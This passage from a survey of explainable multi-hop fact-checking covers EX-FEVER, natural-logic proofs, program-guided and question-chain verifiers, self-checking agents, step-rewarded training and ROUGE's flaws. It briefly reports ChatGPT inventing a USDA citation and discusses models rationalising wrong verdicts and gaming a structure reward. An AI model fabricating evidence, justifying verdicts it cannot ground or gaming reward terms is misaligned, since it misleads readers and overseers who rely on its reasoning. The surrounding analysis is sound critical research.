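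Four sentences copied from different parts of an article rarely read well together, so Kotonya and Toni trained a summariser on PUBHEALTH to write new text. Another version was trained on fact-checks and news outside public health. Both models learned the style of explanations more reliably than their logic. For the Obamacare claim, the PUBHEALTH model wrote that the Affordable Care Act does not require Medicare to admit patients "after paying the Part B deductible", and then added, "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage." The other version produced better sentences in the Snopes format, but under the heading "What's false" it put a correct statement, that no provision sets an upper age limit on Medicare.

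Generated explanations did not clearly score better than copied sentences on the usual metrics of the time. *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* reports that Kazemi and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 write explanations for LIAR-PLUS and found that a method that copied sentences scored higher.

Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021), in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, tried something in between. They started from extracted sentences and improved them through many small edits, with no examples of good editing to learn from. At each step, the program picks a phrase at random and does one of three things: it deletes the phrase, moves it, or inserts a word before it that a language model considers likely. A scoring function then compares the new text $c$ with the original sentences $s$:

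$$f(c) = f_{\text{flu}}(c)^{\alpha} \cdot f_{\text{sem}}(s, c) \cdot f_{\text{len}}(c)^{\gamma} \cdot f_{\text{ent}}(c)^{\delta}$$

The factors reward fluency (the probability GPT-2 assigns to the text), similarity of meaning to the original, brevity, and the number of named entities. Each factor's exponent sets its weight. The program keeps an edit if the new score divided by the old one exceeds a threshold, and it rejects any text shorter than 40 tokens. Finally, a grammar checker and a paraphrasing model clean up the text.

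The edited explanations were easier to read. On PUBHEALTH, the average reading-ease score rose from 48.6 (college level) to 61.4 (plain English). Two annotators compared the edited and unedited versions of 40 PUBHEALTH explanations, and both rated the edited version more fluent more often than the unedited one. On LIAR-PLUS, the annotators disagreed about which version was more fluent but agreed that editing had lost content. They thought the unedited text covered the important points better in 42.5% and 40% of pairs, respectively, and the edited text in 0% and 5%.

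Editing could also change the meaning. One PUBHEALTH claim was about a rumour that Muslim men had shot at hikers in California. An extracted sentence reports no evidence of a crime by "any of the subjects who were detained". After editing and paraphrasing, the explanation reports no evidence of a crime by "any of the campers or hikers", who were the victims in the rumour. The scoring function couldn't prevent this because it measures whether keywords and the text as a whole keep a similar meaning, and the words "crime", "campers" and "hikers" are all still present. It doesn't check who did what to whom, which an explanation of a multi-hop claim has to get right.

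### How *EX-FEVER* was built

None of these datasets combines multi-hop Wikipedia claims with human-written explanations, a gap *EX-FEVER* aims to fill. It starts from the 50,000 most popular Wikipedia pages and follows hyperlinks from each to form 25 chains of three articles. Annotators received a random selection of these chains and could skip any whose links made little sense. For each chain they kept, they wrote three claims, one for each label.

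Annotators wrote the supported claim first. For example, Wikipedia's article on "Bohemian Rhapsody" places the song on Queen's 1975 album *A Night at the Opera*, and the article on the album gives its release date. An annotator who replaces the album's title with that date gets the claim that "Bohemian Rhapsody" is a song by Queen for their 1975 album released on 21 November 1975. For a three-hop claim, the annotator repeats this step.

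Annotators wrote the refuted claim by changing the supported one. They could swap an entity, for instance turning an American musician into an Australian one, or reverse a logical word or phrase, such as changing "smaller" to "larger" or "during the 1960s" to "before the 1960s". They added or removed a negation only as a last resort.

An annotator could produce a claim labelled "not enough information" by keeping the supported claim and removing one of the articles at random, or by keeping the articles and writing a claim unrelated to them. All two-hop claims with this label used the second method, on the grounds that a single remaining article would make the gap too easy to detect. Three-hop claims used either method with equal probability.

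The finished dataset has 61,265 claims, of which 33,524 need two hops and 27,741 need three. Each label covers about a third of them.

Explanations follow the pattern of the John Mayer example, with one sentence summarising each gold article. For a refuted claim, the explanation also points out the error. If the claim about Queen gave the date as 21 December, the explanation would state that the album came out on "21 November 1975, not 21 December 1975".

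When an article had been removed, the explanation summarises the remaining articles and identifies what is missing. If the claim was unrelated to the articles, the explanation is only that there is no information. For example, the explanation for the claim that Louise Simonson won an award for Outstanding Achievement in Comic Arts is that there is no information showing that she did.

This last format is a weakness because it restates the claim after a fixed opening and contains no chain of reasoning. If annotators followed the procedure, they used it for all 11,412 two-hop claims with not enough information and about half of the 8,941 three-hop ones, or nearly 16,000 of the 20,353 explanations for that label. A model can imitate these explanations perfectly without learning to find a missing link. The opening words also reveal the verdict, which may be one reason a classifier trained on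 the gold explanations predicted the verdict almost without error.

The explanations in *EX-FEVER* average 35.21 words, with 28.39 for two-hop claims and 43.45 for three-hop claims. The annotators, hired through the data company Appen, first trained for two weeks. Inspectors reviewed their submissions and returned inadequate ones with suggestions, and a round of validation followed every 15,000 items. The work cost 130,000 yuan, or about 2.2 yuan an item. *EX-FEVER* reports no score for agreement between annotators, so it is unknown how differently two people would explain the same claim.

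### From retrieved articles to an explanation

The *EX-FEVER* baseline retrieves articles, writes a summary of them that serves as the explanation, and passes the claim and the summary to a classifier, which gives the verdict. The experiments date from 2023, although the conference paper came out in August 2024.

Retrieval begins with a word-matching search that keeps 200 articles, which one of two trained models then ranks. The BERT-based retriever scores each article against the claim separately. MDR chooses an article, adds what it has found to the query, and searches again, which suits claims that don't name a bridge entity.

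MDR retrieved exactly the gold articles for 43.3% of claims, compared with 32.4% for the BERT-based retriever. But the BERT-based retriever had the higher hit rate, which counts gold articles anywhere near the top of the list. Within the top six articles, its hit rate was 66.1% and MDR's was 55.0%. Both rates rose slowly as more articles were included, reaching 74.0% for the BERT-based retriever and 68.6% for MDR at 30 articles.

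*EX-FEVER* used BART, a text-generation model from 2019, as the summariser and trained it on the gold explanations. In testing, BART received the top five articles from either retriever. *EX-FEVER* also prompted GPT-3.5 for explanations on a sample of 1,000 claims, once with no examples and once with three.

| Explanations on *EX-FEVER*, 2023 | Articles supplied | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Length |
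|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Top five from BERT-based retriever | 46.9 | 32.8 | 35.5 | 46.1 |
| BART | Top five from MDR | 54.9 | 41.3 | 49.4 | 54.8 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | Gold | 52.3 | 33.7 | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | Gold | 60.0 | 42.9 | 57.7 | 48.6 |

BART did better with MDR's articles even though MDR had a lower hit rate. *EX-FEVER* concludes that exact retrieval matters more than including the gold articles somewhere in a longer list, because BART can read only a limited amount of text. That seems plausible, but BART got five articles in both cases, so the order of the articles or the choice of irrelevant ones may also have made a difference.

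They also conclude that GPT-3.5 with three examples outperforms BART at explaining. The table doesn't support this, because GPT-3.5 was given the gold articles while BART had to use whatever the retriever found. Without examples, GPT-3.5 scored lower than BART on all three measures, even with the gold articles. Part of the improvement from the three examples probably came from showing GPT-3.5 the format of a gold explanation. Its answers became shorter, though they were still longer than the gold ones. The scores date from 2023 and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of what a current model would write.

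### How retrieval errors reach the explanation

The share of claims with every gold article in the top five can't exceed the hit rate for the top six, however a hit is defined. The BART baseline therefore lacked at least one gold article for at least 45% of claims with MDR and at least 34% with the BERT-based retriever.

Suppose the missing article in the John Mayer example is the one on Columbia Records. If BART uses only the articles it has, the explanation will be grounded but insufficient. If it writes the sentence about Sony anyway, from its training data or by guessing from the claim, the explanation may look complete, but that sentence isn't grounded.

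A wrong article, such as the page for the other Ford Fusion, can cause a worse error than a missing one. Even an accurate summary of it can contradict the claim, and the classifier may then refute a correct claim. The final verdict can therefore be wrong even when each stage works as intended on its own input.

BART's training probably made things worse. Its training input always included all the gold articles, plus two or three irrelevant ones to make five. For supported and refuted claims, it therefore learned to ignore extra articles but never saw an example with a necessary one missing. Some training claims did have an article removed, but as explained above, most of the not-enough-information examples pair a claim with unrelated articles. Qiu and colleagues' models handled related but incomplete evidence badly after training on placeholders, so it would be surprising if BART had learned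 to notice when a necessary article was missing.

The benchmark also penalizes a system for reporting that evidence is missing. If the system had no evidence about the owner of Columbia Records, an explanation saying so and a verdict of "not enough information" would both be correct for the evidence it had. But it would lose points on both, because the gold label is "supported" and the gold explanation names Sony.

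Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a similar bottleneck on the open web. Their baseline also uses BART for justifications, and its score for similarity to the gold text fell from 0.28 with gold evidence to 0.07 with retrieved evidence. Much of that fall comes from a scoring rule that gives zero to any justification whose evidence is too unlike the gold evidence, but retrieval was also weak. When they checked 20 claims by hand, the search results contained useful evidence for only nine.

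### Writing to a given verdict

The *EX-FEVER* baseline generates an explanation before the verdict, so a bad explanation can lead to a wrong verdict. Asking for the verdict first removes that risk, but the explanation then can't inform the verdict. The prompts for GPT-3.5 asked for a label and then an explanation. Its accuracy was 47.9% with or without the request for an explanation, as one would expect when the label comes first.

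With three examples, accuracy rose to 58.7%. Even when given all the gold articles, GPT-3.5 mislabeled about four claims in ten and then generated explanations for the wrong labels. The explanations from this setting have the highest ROUGE scores in the table. An explanation of a wrong verdict can share most of its words with the gold explanation, since both name the same people, records and dates and may differ only by the word "not".

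Every detail in the Mayer claim is correct, so a model told to justify a verdict of "refuted" has no grounded and sufficient explanation to give. A careful model would object to the instruction. But a fluent writer can nearly always produce an argument for a given verdict, and a model that has learned to fit its text to the verdict will look for something to fault. It might treat the original release of *Inside Wants Out* on another record label as a contradiction of the re-release on Columbia.

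A system can reach a correct verdict and still give unsound reasons for it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT, which had no access to search, for verdicts and evidence. One claim was that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. ChatGPT correctly labelled it "supported" but cited as evidence a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. The invented statement put vitamin A at 338%, which contradicts the claim.

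Few studies directly test what the verdict adds when a model generates an explanation. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues included the predicted verdict in BART's input, the justifications got no closer to the gold text, possibly because BART could already infer from the evidence which verdict to justify. Camburu and colleagues (2018) compared explaining before and after predicting in a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Atanasova and colleagues report that explaining first gave better explanations but less accurate predictions.

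Many of the people who wrote these explanations already knew the verdict. A PolitiFact journalist sums up after reaching a ruling, and *EX-FEVER*'s annotators had written each claim to fit its label. AVeriTeC's annotators are the exception, because they had to work out a verdict from the questions and answers. But all these datasets pair explanations with verdicts that their makers accept as correct. Apart from annotation errors, a model trained on them learns only from arguments for correct verdicts, so it gets no practice at recognizing when the evidence doesn't support the verdict it is explaining.

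## Explanations assembled from the steps of verification

A model asked to justify a given verdict can almost always produce a justification. One remedy is to split the check into small steps, record what each step returns, and show the reader that record instead of a separately written explanation. Some developers call such a system faithful by construction because it computes the verdict from the record. Whether they are right depends on what each step records and where that content comes from.

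### Proofs built from phrase substitutions

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) uses natural logic, which works directly on ordinary phrases instead of translating them into formulas. A version of BART trained for the task takes a claim and five retrieved evidence sentences, and goes through the claim from left to right. At each step it outputs a phrase from the claim, a phrase from the evidence to replace it, and a symbol for the relation between the two. The software blocks any phrase that doesn't occur in the claim or the evidence, so BART can't output a made-up quotation.

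In the table, $c$ is everything the claim's phrase applies to, $e$ is everything the evidence's phrase applies to, and $U$ is everything there is. The last column gives the verdict when every other step in the proof is an equivalence.

| Relation | Definition | Claim phrase and its replacement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | $e = c$ | "over 1.8 million", same words | Supported |
| Forward entailment | $e \subset c$ | "soccer team", "professional association football club" | Supported |
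| Reverse entailment | $e \supset c$ | "The Trial", "novel" | Not enough information |
| Negation | $e \cap c = \emptyset,\ e \cup c = U$ | "a short story", "not a short story" | Refuted |
| Alternation | $e \cap c = \emptyset,\ e \cup c \neq U$ | "short story", "novel" | Refuted |
| Independence | all other cases | "feeds", "attracting" | Not enough information |

A finite automaton, which is a fixed set of rules, determines the verdict from the sequence of relations alone. It starts at "supported", and each relation either keeps the current verdict or changes it.

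When a proof moves from one evidence sentence to another, it also inserts the name that links them. For the John Mayer claim, it would have to insert *Inside Wants Out* and Columbia Records, so the reader would see both bridge entities. But ProoFVer was less accurate on claims that need several evidence sentences, labelling 67.5% of them correctly on FEVER's development set, compared with 81.6% of the rest. Its best version reached 79.5% accuracy on the test set, the highest on the FEVER leaderboard at the time.

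Krishna and colleagues also tested whether people could follow the proofs. Fifteen researchers and graduate students, mostly in computing, read a claim with either its proof, written in plain English instead of symbols, or the five evidence sentences, and predicted the system's label. They were right 81.7% of the time with proofs and 69.4% with the sentences. When the label was "not enough information", accuracy was about equal, at 66.7% and 65%, partly because people filled gaps from their own knowledge. The test shows that the proofs make the system more predictable, but not that they help people notice when it is wrong.

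The automaton is transparent, but BART still chooses the relations, and the proof doesn't explain why it chose them. For the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh, BART replaced "is mistakenly attributed" with "is a single by" and marked the step as forward entailment, and the automaton returned "supported". When Krishna and colleagues deleted "mistakenly", the relations stayed the same, so the word had no effect on them. A careful reader could still find the bad step in the proof, which would be impossible with only a label.

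The training proofs also have a weakness, because a program generated them. It aligned phrases and looked up their relations in resources such as WordNet, a database of word meanings. If a relation was still undecided, the program kept only the options that led the automaton to the gold verdict, so some of the proofs that BART learned from were worked out backwards from the verdict. A further filter used FEVER's records of how annotators had altered each claim. Without those records, accuracy on the development set fell from 80.2% to 58.3%, although a classifier trained on 60,000 of them recovered nearly all the loss. A later system, *QA-NatVer* (2023), keeps the logic but uses question answering to choose each relation.

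### Programs of small checks

Natural logic compares phrases one pair at a time, which is awkward when a claim describes its entities instead of naming them. In *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had a language model first write a plan for the whole check. Their system, ProgramFC, gives 20 examples and a new claim to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Codex returns a short program that can call three functions. `Question` returns an answer, `Verify` returns true or false for a simple statement, and `Predict` combines earlier results with "and", "or" and "not". FLAN-T5, a smaller model from Google, carries out the `Question` and `Verify` calls.

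In this format, a program for the Mayer claim could look like this:

```
fact_1 = Verify("John Mayer is an American singer-songwriter.")
answer_1 = Question("What was John Mayer's debut EP?")
answer_2 = Question("Which record label later re-released {answer_1}?")
fact_2 = Verify("{answer_2} is an American record label.")
fact_3 = Verify("Sony Music Entertainment owns {answer_2}.")
label = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2 and fact_3)
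```

With the three gold articles, `answer_1` should be *Inside Wants Out* and `answer_2` should be Columbia Records. All three facts are then true, so the label is too. The reader sees the program with these values filled in. If the claim had named Universal, `fact_3` would be false, and the reader would see that the claim failed at that step.

The program also never checks that a label re-released the EP. That part of the claim appears only as an assumption in the second question. If no label had re-released the EP, FLAN-T5 would probably still return a name, perhaps that of the original label, and the program would go on to check who owns it. An extra line verifying that `{answer_2}` re-released `{answer_1}` would fix this. The format also has no way to report missing evidence, because `Verify` must return true or false even when the article on Columbia Records is absent.

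Such planning errors become more common as the number of hops grows. Pan and colleagues had annotators examine 300 claims from *HoVer* that ProgramFC got wrong, 100 for each number of hops. For two-hop claims, 71% of the programs were correct and the error occurred when they were executed. For four-hop claims, only 23% of the programs were correct, and 57% had the wrong structure. One such claim stated that the ghost town of Emery is near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up which city is near Emery and which city is close to the turnpike, then checked whether the two cities were near each other. It should have checked whether Emery was near the second city.

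A correct plan helps with both finding evidence and judging the claim. Each answer supplies a name to use in the next search, which raised the share of gold paragraphs found for four-hop claims by 37.1%. With gold evidence, an 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 that followed programs did about as well on four-hop claims as an 11-billion-parameter version that judged them directly. But in *HoVer*, the steps needed to check a claim are mostly explicit in its wording. For "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", the planner has to infer that it should compare two dates the claim doesn't mention, and Codex struggled with such claims.

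*EX-FEVER* tried the same method in 2023, with GPT-3.5 as the planner. Accuracy was 64.9% with gold evidence, 51.7% with retrieved evidence and 47.3% with none. GPT-3.5 reached 58.7% when prompted directly with three examples and gold evidence. *EX-FEVER* therefore concluded that the model was better at planning a check than at giving the verdict.

### Chains of questions

*QACHECK* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) bases each question on the answers so far, whereas a program fixes every step before the system has processed any evidence. InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, takes the claim and the questions already answered and determines whether it can judge the claim. If it can't, it generates the next question. A separate module answers, and InstructGPT checks whether the answer is useful and adds new information. The loop ends when there is enough information or after a set number of rounds,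 five by default. A final module uses the collected questions and answers to label the claim "supported" or "refuted" and write a rationale.

A chain for the Mayer claim could run as follows:

| Question | Answer | Enough to judge the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is John Mayer, and what was his debut EP? | An American singer-songwriter; *Inside Wants Out* | No |
| Which label later re-released *Inside Wants Out*? | Columbia Records | No |
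| What is Columbia Records, and who owns it? | An American record label; Sony Music Entertainment | Yes |

The reader sees every question and answer, each with a passage of evidence, followed by the verdict and rationale. This is probably the easiest of these records to read. But a language model fills in the last column and, like a person who already knows who owns Columbia, it may answer "yes" after the second row. The chain would then reach the right verdict without the Sony link.

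The passages are also suspect. QACheck has three interchangeable answering modules. One searches Wikipedia, and another has FLAN-T5 answer from its parameters alone. In the default module, InstructGPT "recites" a relevant passage from its parameters, and a second model reads the answer from that passage. Pan and colleagues describe the text shown beside each answer as retrieved evidence, but in the default setting InstructGPT generated it. A reader who sees a passage about Columbia Records cannot tell whether it appears in Wikipedia.

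### Agents that recheck their answers

ReflectFact (Zhao et al., 2026) tries to directly address the problem of models answering from memory. It uses GPT-4o-mini and takes a claim and its gold evidence as input. The first stage replaces descriptions in the claim with names. *Locate* finds a description and turns it into a question, such as "Which EP was John Mayer's debut?" *Search* answers the question from the evidence, and *Replace* puts the answer, *Inside Wants Out*, into the claim in place of the description. The second stage breaks the rewritten claim into smaller questions and answers each from the evidence. Finally, the model receives a fixed template containing the rewritten claim and these answers, but not the evidence, and completes it with "true" or "false". The completed template can serve as the explanation.

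Two kinds of recheck run alongside these stages. For any step that reads evidence, the model answers the question $q$ twice, once with the evidence $e$ and once without:

$$a = S(q, e), \qquad a^{p} = S(q, \varnothing)$$

If the answers match, $a$ may have come from memory. The system then asks again and requires a verbatim quotation $e^{*}$ from the evidence:

$$\hat{a} = S(q, e, e^{*})$$

It makes sense to act on this suspicion, but a match is weak evidence of a problem. GPT-4o-mini can very likely name the owner of Columbia Records from its training, so its answer would match with or without the article. On claims about famous people and companies, the recheck will run at almost every hop and mostly confirm correct answers. As in the Berlin example, a quotation also doesn't prove that the answer came from the evidence.

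The other recheck covers steps that rewrite or combine text, including the replacement that hid the wrong year in the *War Dogs* claim. The same model gets the step's input and output, with a reminder that the task is fact-checking and that it must report any inconsistency, and redoes the step if it finds one. Removing this recheck lowered macro-F1 by 2.6 to 3.9 points, depending on the dataset and number of hops. Removing the check on memory lowered it by about 1 point on *HoVer* and 2.5 to 2.7 points on *EX-FEVER*.

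Zhao and colleagues have the model check its own work because, they argue, language models are better at verifying than at generating. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, found otherwise on a related task, multi-hop question answering. A model writes one step at a time, each a single fact linking two entities, and a verifier checks the step against the passages before the model writes the next. If the step fails, the verifier diagnoses the error and gives advice for a new attempt. Average accuracy across five small models was 76.7% without a verifier, 75.2% when each model checked itself, and 85.6% with a separate model trained as the verifier. Self-checking helped only Llama 3.1 8B and hurt the other four models.

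The tasks, models and prompts all differ, so the results don't refute Zhao and colleagues. Kwon and colleagues also gave their verifier an advantage by training it on examples from the three datasets they tested on. But on 300 questions, self-checking also lowered the newer GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 86.7% to 84.3%, while the separate verifier raised it to 90.0%. A designer who can run a second model should probably use one. Unlike ReflectFact, SAFE also has a way to handle missing evidence. When Kwon and colleagues removed a needed passage and trained the verifier to notice the gap and write a search query, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 85.8%.

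### Rewarding the steps during training

Bu and colleagues trained a model to write a better record from the start. Their method, SCM-GRPO, has the model write its reasoning as a graph. Each node is either a fact from the evidence or an inference, and each inference must list the earlier nodes it depends on. For the Mayer claim, the graph could include one fact from each of the three articles. One inference would combine the facts about Mayer and the EP to identify Columbia as the label, and a final inference would add Sony's ownership to reach the verdict.

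A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote 10,539 graphs as training examples. Bu and colleagues discarded 96 with the wrong verdict and 3 with the wrong length. This filter doesn't check the reasoning, so a graph that reaches the correct verdict through bad reasoning stays in. The larger model was right 99% of the time, which is odd because no model in the paper's main results exceeds 83%.

After learning to copy these graphs, Qwen3-8B went through reinforcement learning. For each claim it wrote a group of answers, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The score of an answer is

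$$R = R_c + \beta_s R_s + \beta_l R_l$$

The correctness reward $R_c$ is a fixed bonus for the right verdict and zero otherwise. The other two concern structure and length:

$$R_s = \gamma \tanh\!\left(\frac{n_E - n_I}{\delta}\right), \qquad R_l = -\lambda\,\mathrm{dist}\big(L, [l_{\min}, l_{\max}]\big)$$

Here $n_E$ is the number of evidence facts, $n_I$ the number of inferences, and $L$ the length of the text in tokens. The distance is zero inside the preferred range, which was 80 to 160 tokens in the best run. The remaining symbols are constants that set the scale and weight of each part.

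The length reward is based on Bu and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises and then falls as chains get longer. They measured length by counting the nodes in graphs from Qwen3-30B-A3B on *EX-FEVER*. Shorter chains worked better for claims with few hops, and very short chains reduced accuracy on claims with many, but the reward applies one range to every claim. It also measures length in tokens rather than nodes. Even so, removing it made training unstable and lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 64.3%.

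The structure reward is easier to game. The Mayer graph has three evidence facts and two inferences, a difference of one. If the model splits the fact about Mayer into his nationality, his profession and his first EP, the difference rises to three and so does the reward, though the graph contains no new information. After training, evidence facts made up 88.7% of all nodes. Bu and colleagues take this as a sign of better grounding, and it may be. But a multi-hop explanation also has to show how the facts connect, and the reward discourages the inference nodes that do this.

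The full method improved on copying alone by 2.1 points in one comparison and 1.2 in another, so most of the model's gain came from the example graphs.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, rewarded the content of the steps instead of their number. Their system, ProFact, learns to write questions about a claim, search for answers and give a verdict. Each stage has a separate reward, and the reward for questions and answers is based on their similarity to those AVeriTeC's annotators wrote. With Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, 47.8% of claims had both the right verdict and evidence close enough to the annotators', compared with 34.4% when only the verdict earned a reward. This kind of reward needs annotated steps, which few datasets have, and it penalises good lines of questioning that no annotator thought of.

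### Verdict scores by number of hops

The following scores come from the 2026 papers by Zhao and colleagues and Bu and colleagues. The two groups used different measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

| System | HoVer, 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | EX-FEVER, 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Macro-F1 (%), Zhao and colleagues** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted directly | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
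| ProgramFC | 76.3 | 68.9 | 65.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| BiDeV, an earlier agent system | 80.1 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| ReflectFact | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 86.7 | 80.6 |
| **Accuracy (%), Bu and colleagues** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted directly | 56.3 | 57.6 | 48.3 | 65.9 | 64.0 |
| ProgramFC with Qwen3-8B | 64.8 | 62.9 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted directly | 72.6 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 81.0 | 73.0 |
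| SCM-GRPO with Qwen3-8B | 73.4 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 82.7 | 75.0 |

ReflectFact scores highest in every column of its group, but it had the gold evidence for every claim, and Zhao and colleagues removed all the *EX-FEVER* claims labelled "not enough information". The system therefore never had to find an article or notice that one was missing. Bu and colleagues also predict only "supported" or "refuted". The 64.9% that *EX-FEVER* reported in 2023 is for three labels, so the higher figures here don't measure progress since then.

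In the original tests of ProgramFC, macro-F1 on four-hop claims dropped 9.1 points, from 66.8 with gold evidence to 57.7 when the system had to search Wikipedia. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) runs all its *HoVer* tests with search, which is closer to what a working fact-checker needs.

The comparisons within each group also favor these systems less than they appear to. On *EX-FEVER*, ReflectFact's strongest rival overall was ProgramFC, the oldest step-by-step system in its group, which beat several newer agents. SCM-GRPO, which was trained on claims from both datasets, beat GPT-3.5 answering without visible reasoning by only 0.9 to 2.0 points. It improved far more on its own base model, which had no such training. A stronger model could easily make up the difference in verdict performance, so the case for these systems depends heavily on their explanations being better.

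### What a visible procedure guarantees

ProoFVer and ProgramFC compute the verdict from recorded values by a fixed rule, so the record is faithful about how the steps combine. For example, if `fact_3` is recorded as false, an "and" over the three facts must also be false. The exception is ProgramFC's stronger version, which runs five programs and takes a majority vote, so any single program shown to the reader may have reached the opposite verdict.

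QACheck, ReflectFact and SCM-GRPO give a weaker guarantee because a language model produces the final label after reading or writing the steps, and it can ignore any of them. Bu and colleagues report a "structural faithfulness" above 95%, but they count a graph as faithful if every inference lists nodes that appear before it. An inference can meet this criterion without following from those nodes, and the model may have reached the verdict for some other reason.

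Even a fixed rule doesn't help with what happens inside a step. Pan and colleagues ran ProgramFC with no evidence, so FLAN-T5 answered every question from memory. Macro-F1 on *HoVer* fell to between 52.9 and 54.3, barely better than guessing. QACheck scored between 52.4 and 55.7 when it generated its own evidence. A reader could not detect the problem from the layout of either record. ProgramFC's programs, for example, have the same functions and the same tidy values with or without evidence.

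A model given evidence, such as the article on Columbia Records, can still answer from memory. Zhao and colleagues examined 40 of ReflectFact's errors and traced 33 to the stage that splits the claim into smaller questions and answers them. They attributed about 24 of those 33 to hallucination by the model, despite the gold evidence and the rechecks. "Faithful by design" is thus a fair description of how the steps connect in some systems, but not of the steps themselves. Experiments have to establish where the answer at each step comes from.

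Breaking a claim into steps makes each step easier to check. The article on who owns Columbia Records need not mention John Mayer, so it can look irrelevant to the whole claim, but it answers the question "Who owns Columbia Records?" *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) measured this effect in question answering. When an entailment model compared passages for later hops with the whole question, it scored 0.546 at telling needed passages from distractors, which is about chance. It scored 0.840 when it compared them with the relevant sub-question.

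An explanation's steps can all be correct without establishing its conclusion. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) therefore judges separately whether each step is sound, whether the steps address the question, whether the evidence supports them, and whether the answer follows from the written steps alone. The last test is needed because every line of the Mayer program could return a correct value, and the written steps would still not establish that Columbia re-released the EP.

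### Verdicts measured, explanations mostly not

Most of these papers present the visible record as a main advantage, yet they test it much less thoroughly than the verdicts. Krishna and colleagues tested it the most. They ran a test on readers and compared the proofs with the words that annotators had changed in 300 claims. The evaluation of QACheck scores only the verdicts. For ProgramFC, the annotators looked only at claims with wrong verdicts, so their results don't show how often a correct verdict came from a faulty program, which is the case a reader is least likely to notice.

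Zhao and colleagues use only ROUGE to compare ReflectFact's filled-in template with *EX-FEVER*'s gold explanations. It scored 56.7 on ROUGE-1, 39.9 on ROUGE-2 and 52.3 on ROUGE-L. They compare these scores with three results from 2023, two of them from BART using retrieved articles, whereas ReflectFact had the gold articles. BART with the better retriever still scored higher on ROUGE-2. The comparison omits the strongest 2023 result, from GPT-3.5 with three examples and gold evidence, which beat ReflectFact on all three measures.

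## Scoring by similarity to a reference and by LLM judges

Most papers on fact-checking explanations grade them automatically, either by measuring how closely the text resembles a gold explanation or by prompting an LLM judge to score it. Both methods cost little to run, but neither score means much until someone has compared it with people's ratings.

### Counting shared words

Researchers designed ROUGE for grading summaries. ROUGE-N counts the n-grams (runs of $N$ consecutive words) that a candidate text shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs. If the n-gram $g$ occurs $r_g$ times in the reference and $c_g$ times in the candidate, then

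$$R_N = \frac{\sum_g \min(c_g, r_g)}{\sum_g r_g}, \qquad P_N = \frac{\sum_g \min(c_g, r_g)}{\sum_g c_g}, \qquad F_N = \frac{2 P_N R_N}{P_N + R_N}$$

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If it has $\ell$ words, the reference $m$ and the candidate $n$, then

$$R_L = \frac{\ell}{m}, \qquad P_L = \frac{\ell}{n}, \qquad F_L = \frac{2 P_L R_L}{P_L + R_L}$$

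Papers usually report $F$, often multiplied by 100.

Take a reference adapted from the Queen example in *EX-FEVER*: "The album was released on 21 November 1975, not 21 December 1975." Here are the scores of two candidates:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The album was released on 21 December 1975, not 21 November 1975 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| It came out on November 21, 1975, so the claimed date is a month late | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

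The first candidate swaps the months, which reverses the meaning. It still contains every word and every adjacent word pair in the reference, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are perfect. ROUGE-L drops only to 10/12, and the ten matched words exclude both months, the only words that moved. The second candidate is correct but shares five words and no adjacent pairs with the reference.

In *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers*, Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024) trained several versions of a small model to explain claims using web search results. All the versions scored between 25.0 and 25.7 on ROUGE-1, but for the same claim, one could begin its explanation with "True" and another with "False".

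They also give an example of a good answer worded differently from the reference. The claim was that 330,000 people a day were being tested for Covid-19 under a UK programme. The journalists' explanation put the real number at around 52,000 in England. A model wrote that 366,397 people had been newly tested in a week, which is about 52,300 a day. The two figures agree, but ROUGE doesn't count them as a match because the strings differ.

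*EX-FEVER* states in its limitations section that "the Rouge score is insufficient" for judging explanations, because it can penalise a different choice of words, as with the second candidate in the table. The first candidate shows a worse problem for a fact-checker, which is that a wrong explanation can receive a high score.

### One reference and several valid chains

A multi-hop claim can share most of its words with the gold explanation but lack the bridge entities, so a system can easily score well by copying the claim without explaining anything. In the John Mayer example, counting hyphenated words as two, 23 of the claim's 24 words occur in the same order in the 46-word gold explanation. If a system copied this claim as its explanation, it would score 0.66 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and 0.56 on ROUGE-2 without naming *Inside Wants Out* or Columbia Records. These scores are higher than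 the averages for GPT-3.5 given three examples, the best 2023 result on the dataset, although one claim can't be compared directly with an average over 1,000.

A system loses points if it finds a valid chain that differs from the reference's. PolitiFact gave two reasons for rejecting the claim about Chinese converts to Islam, and either is enough. But explanations based on each would share few words beyond those in the claim. If the reference gives the date of the video, an explanation based on the fact that Muslims can catch the virus will score badly.

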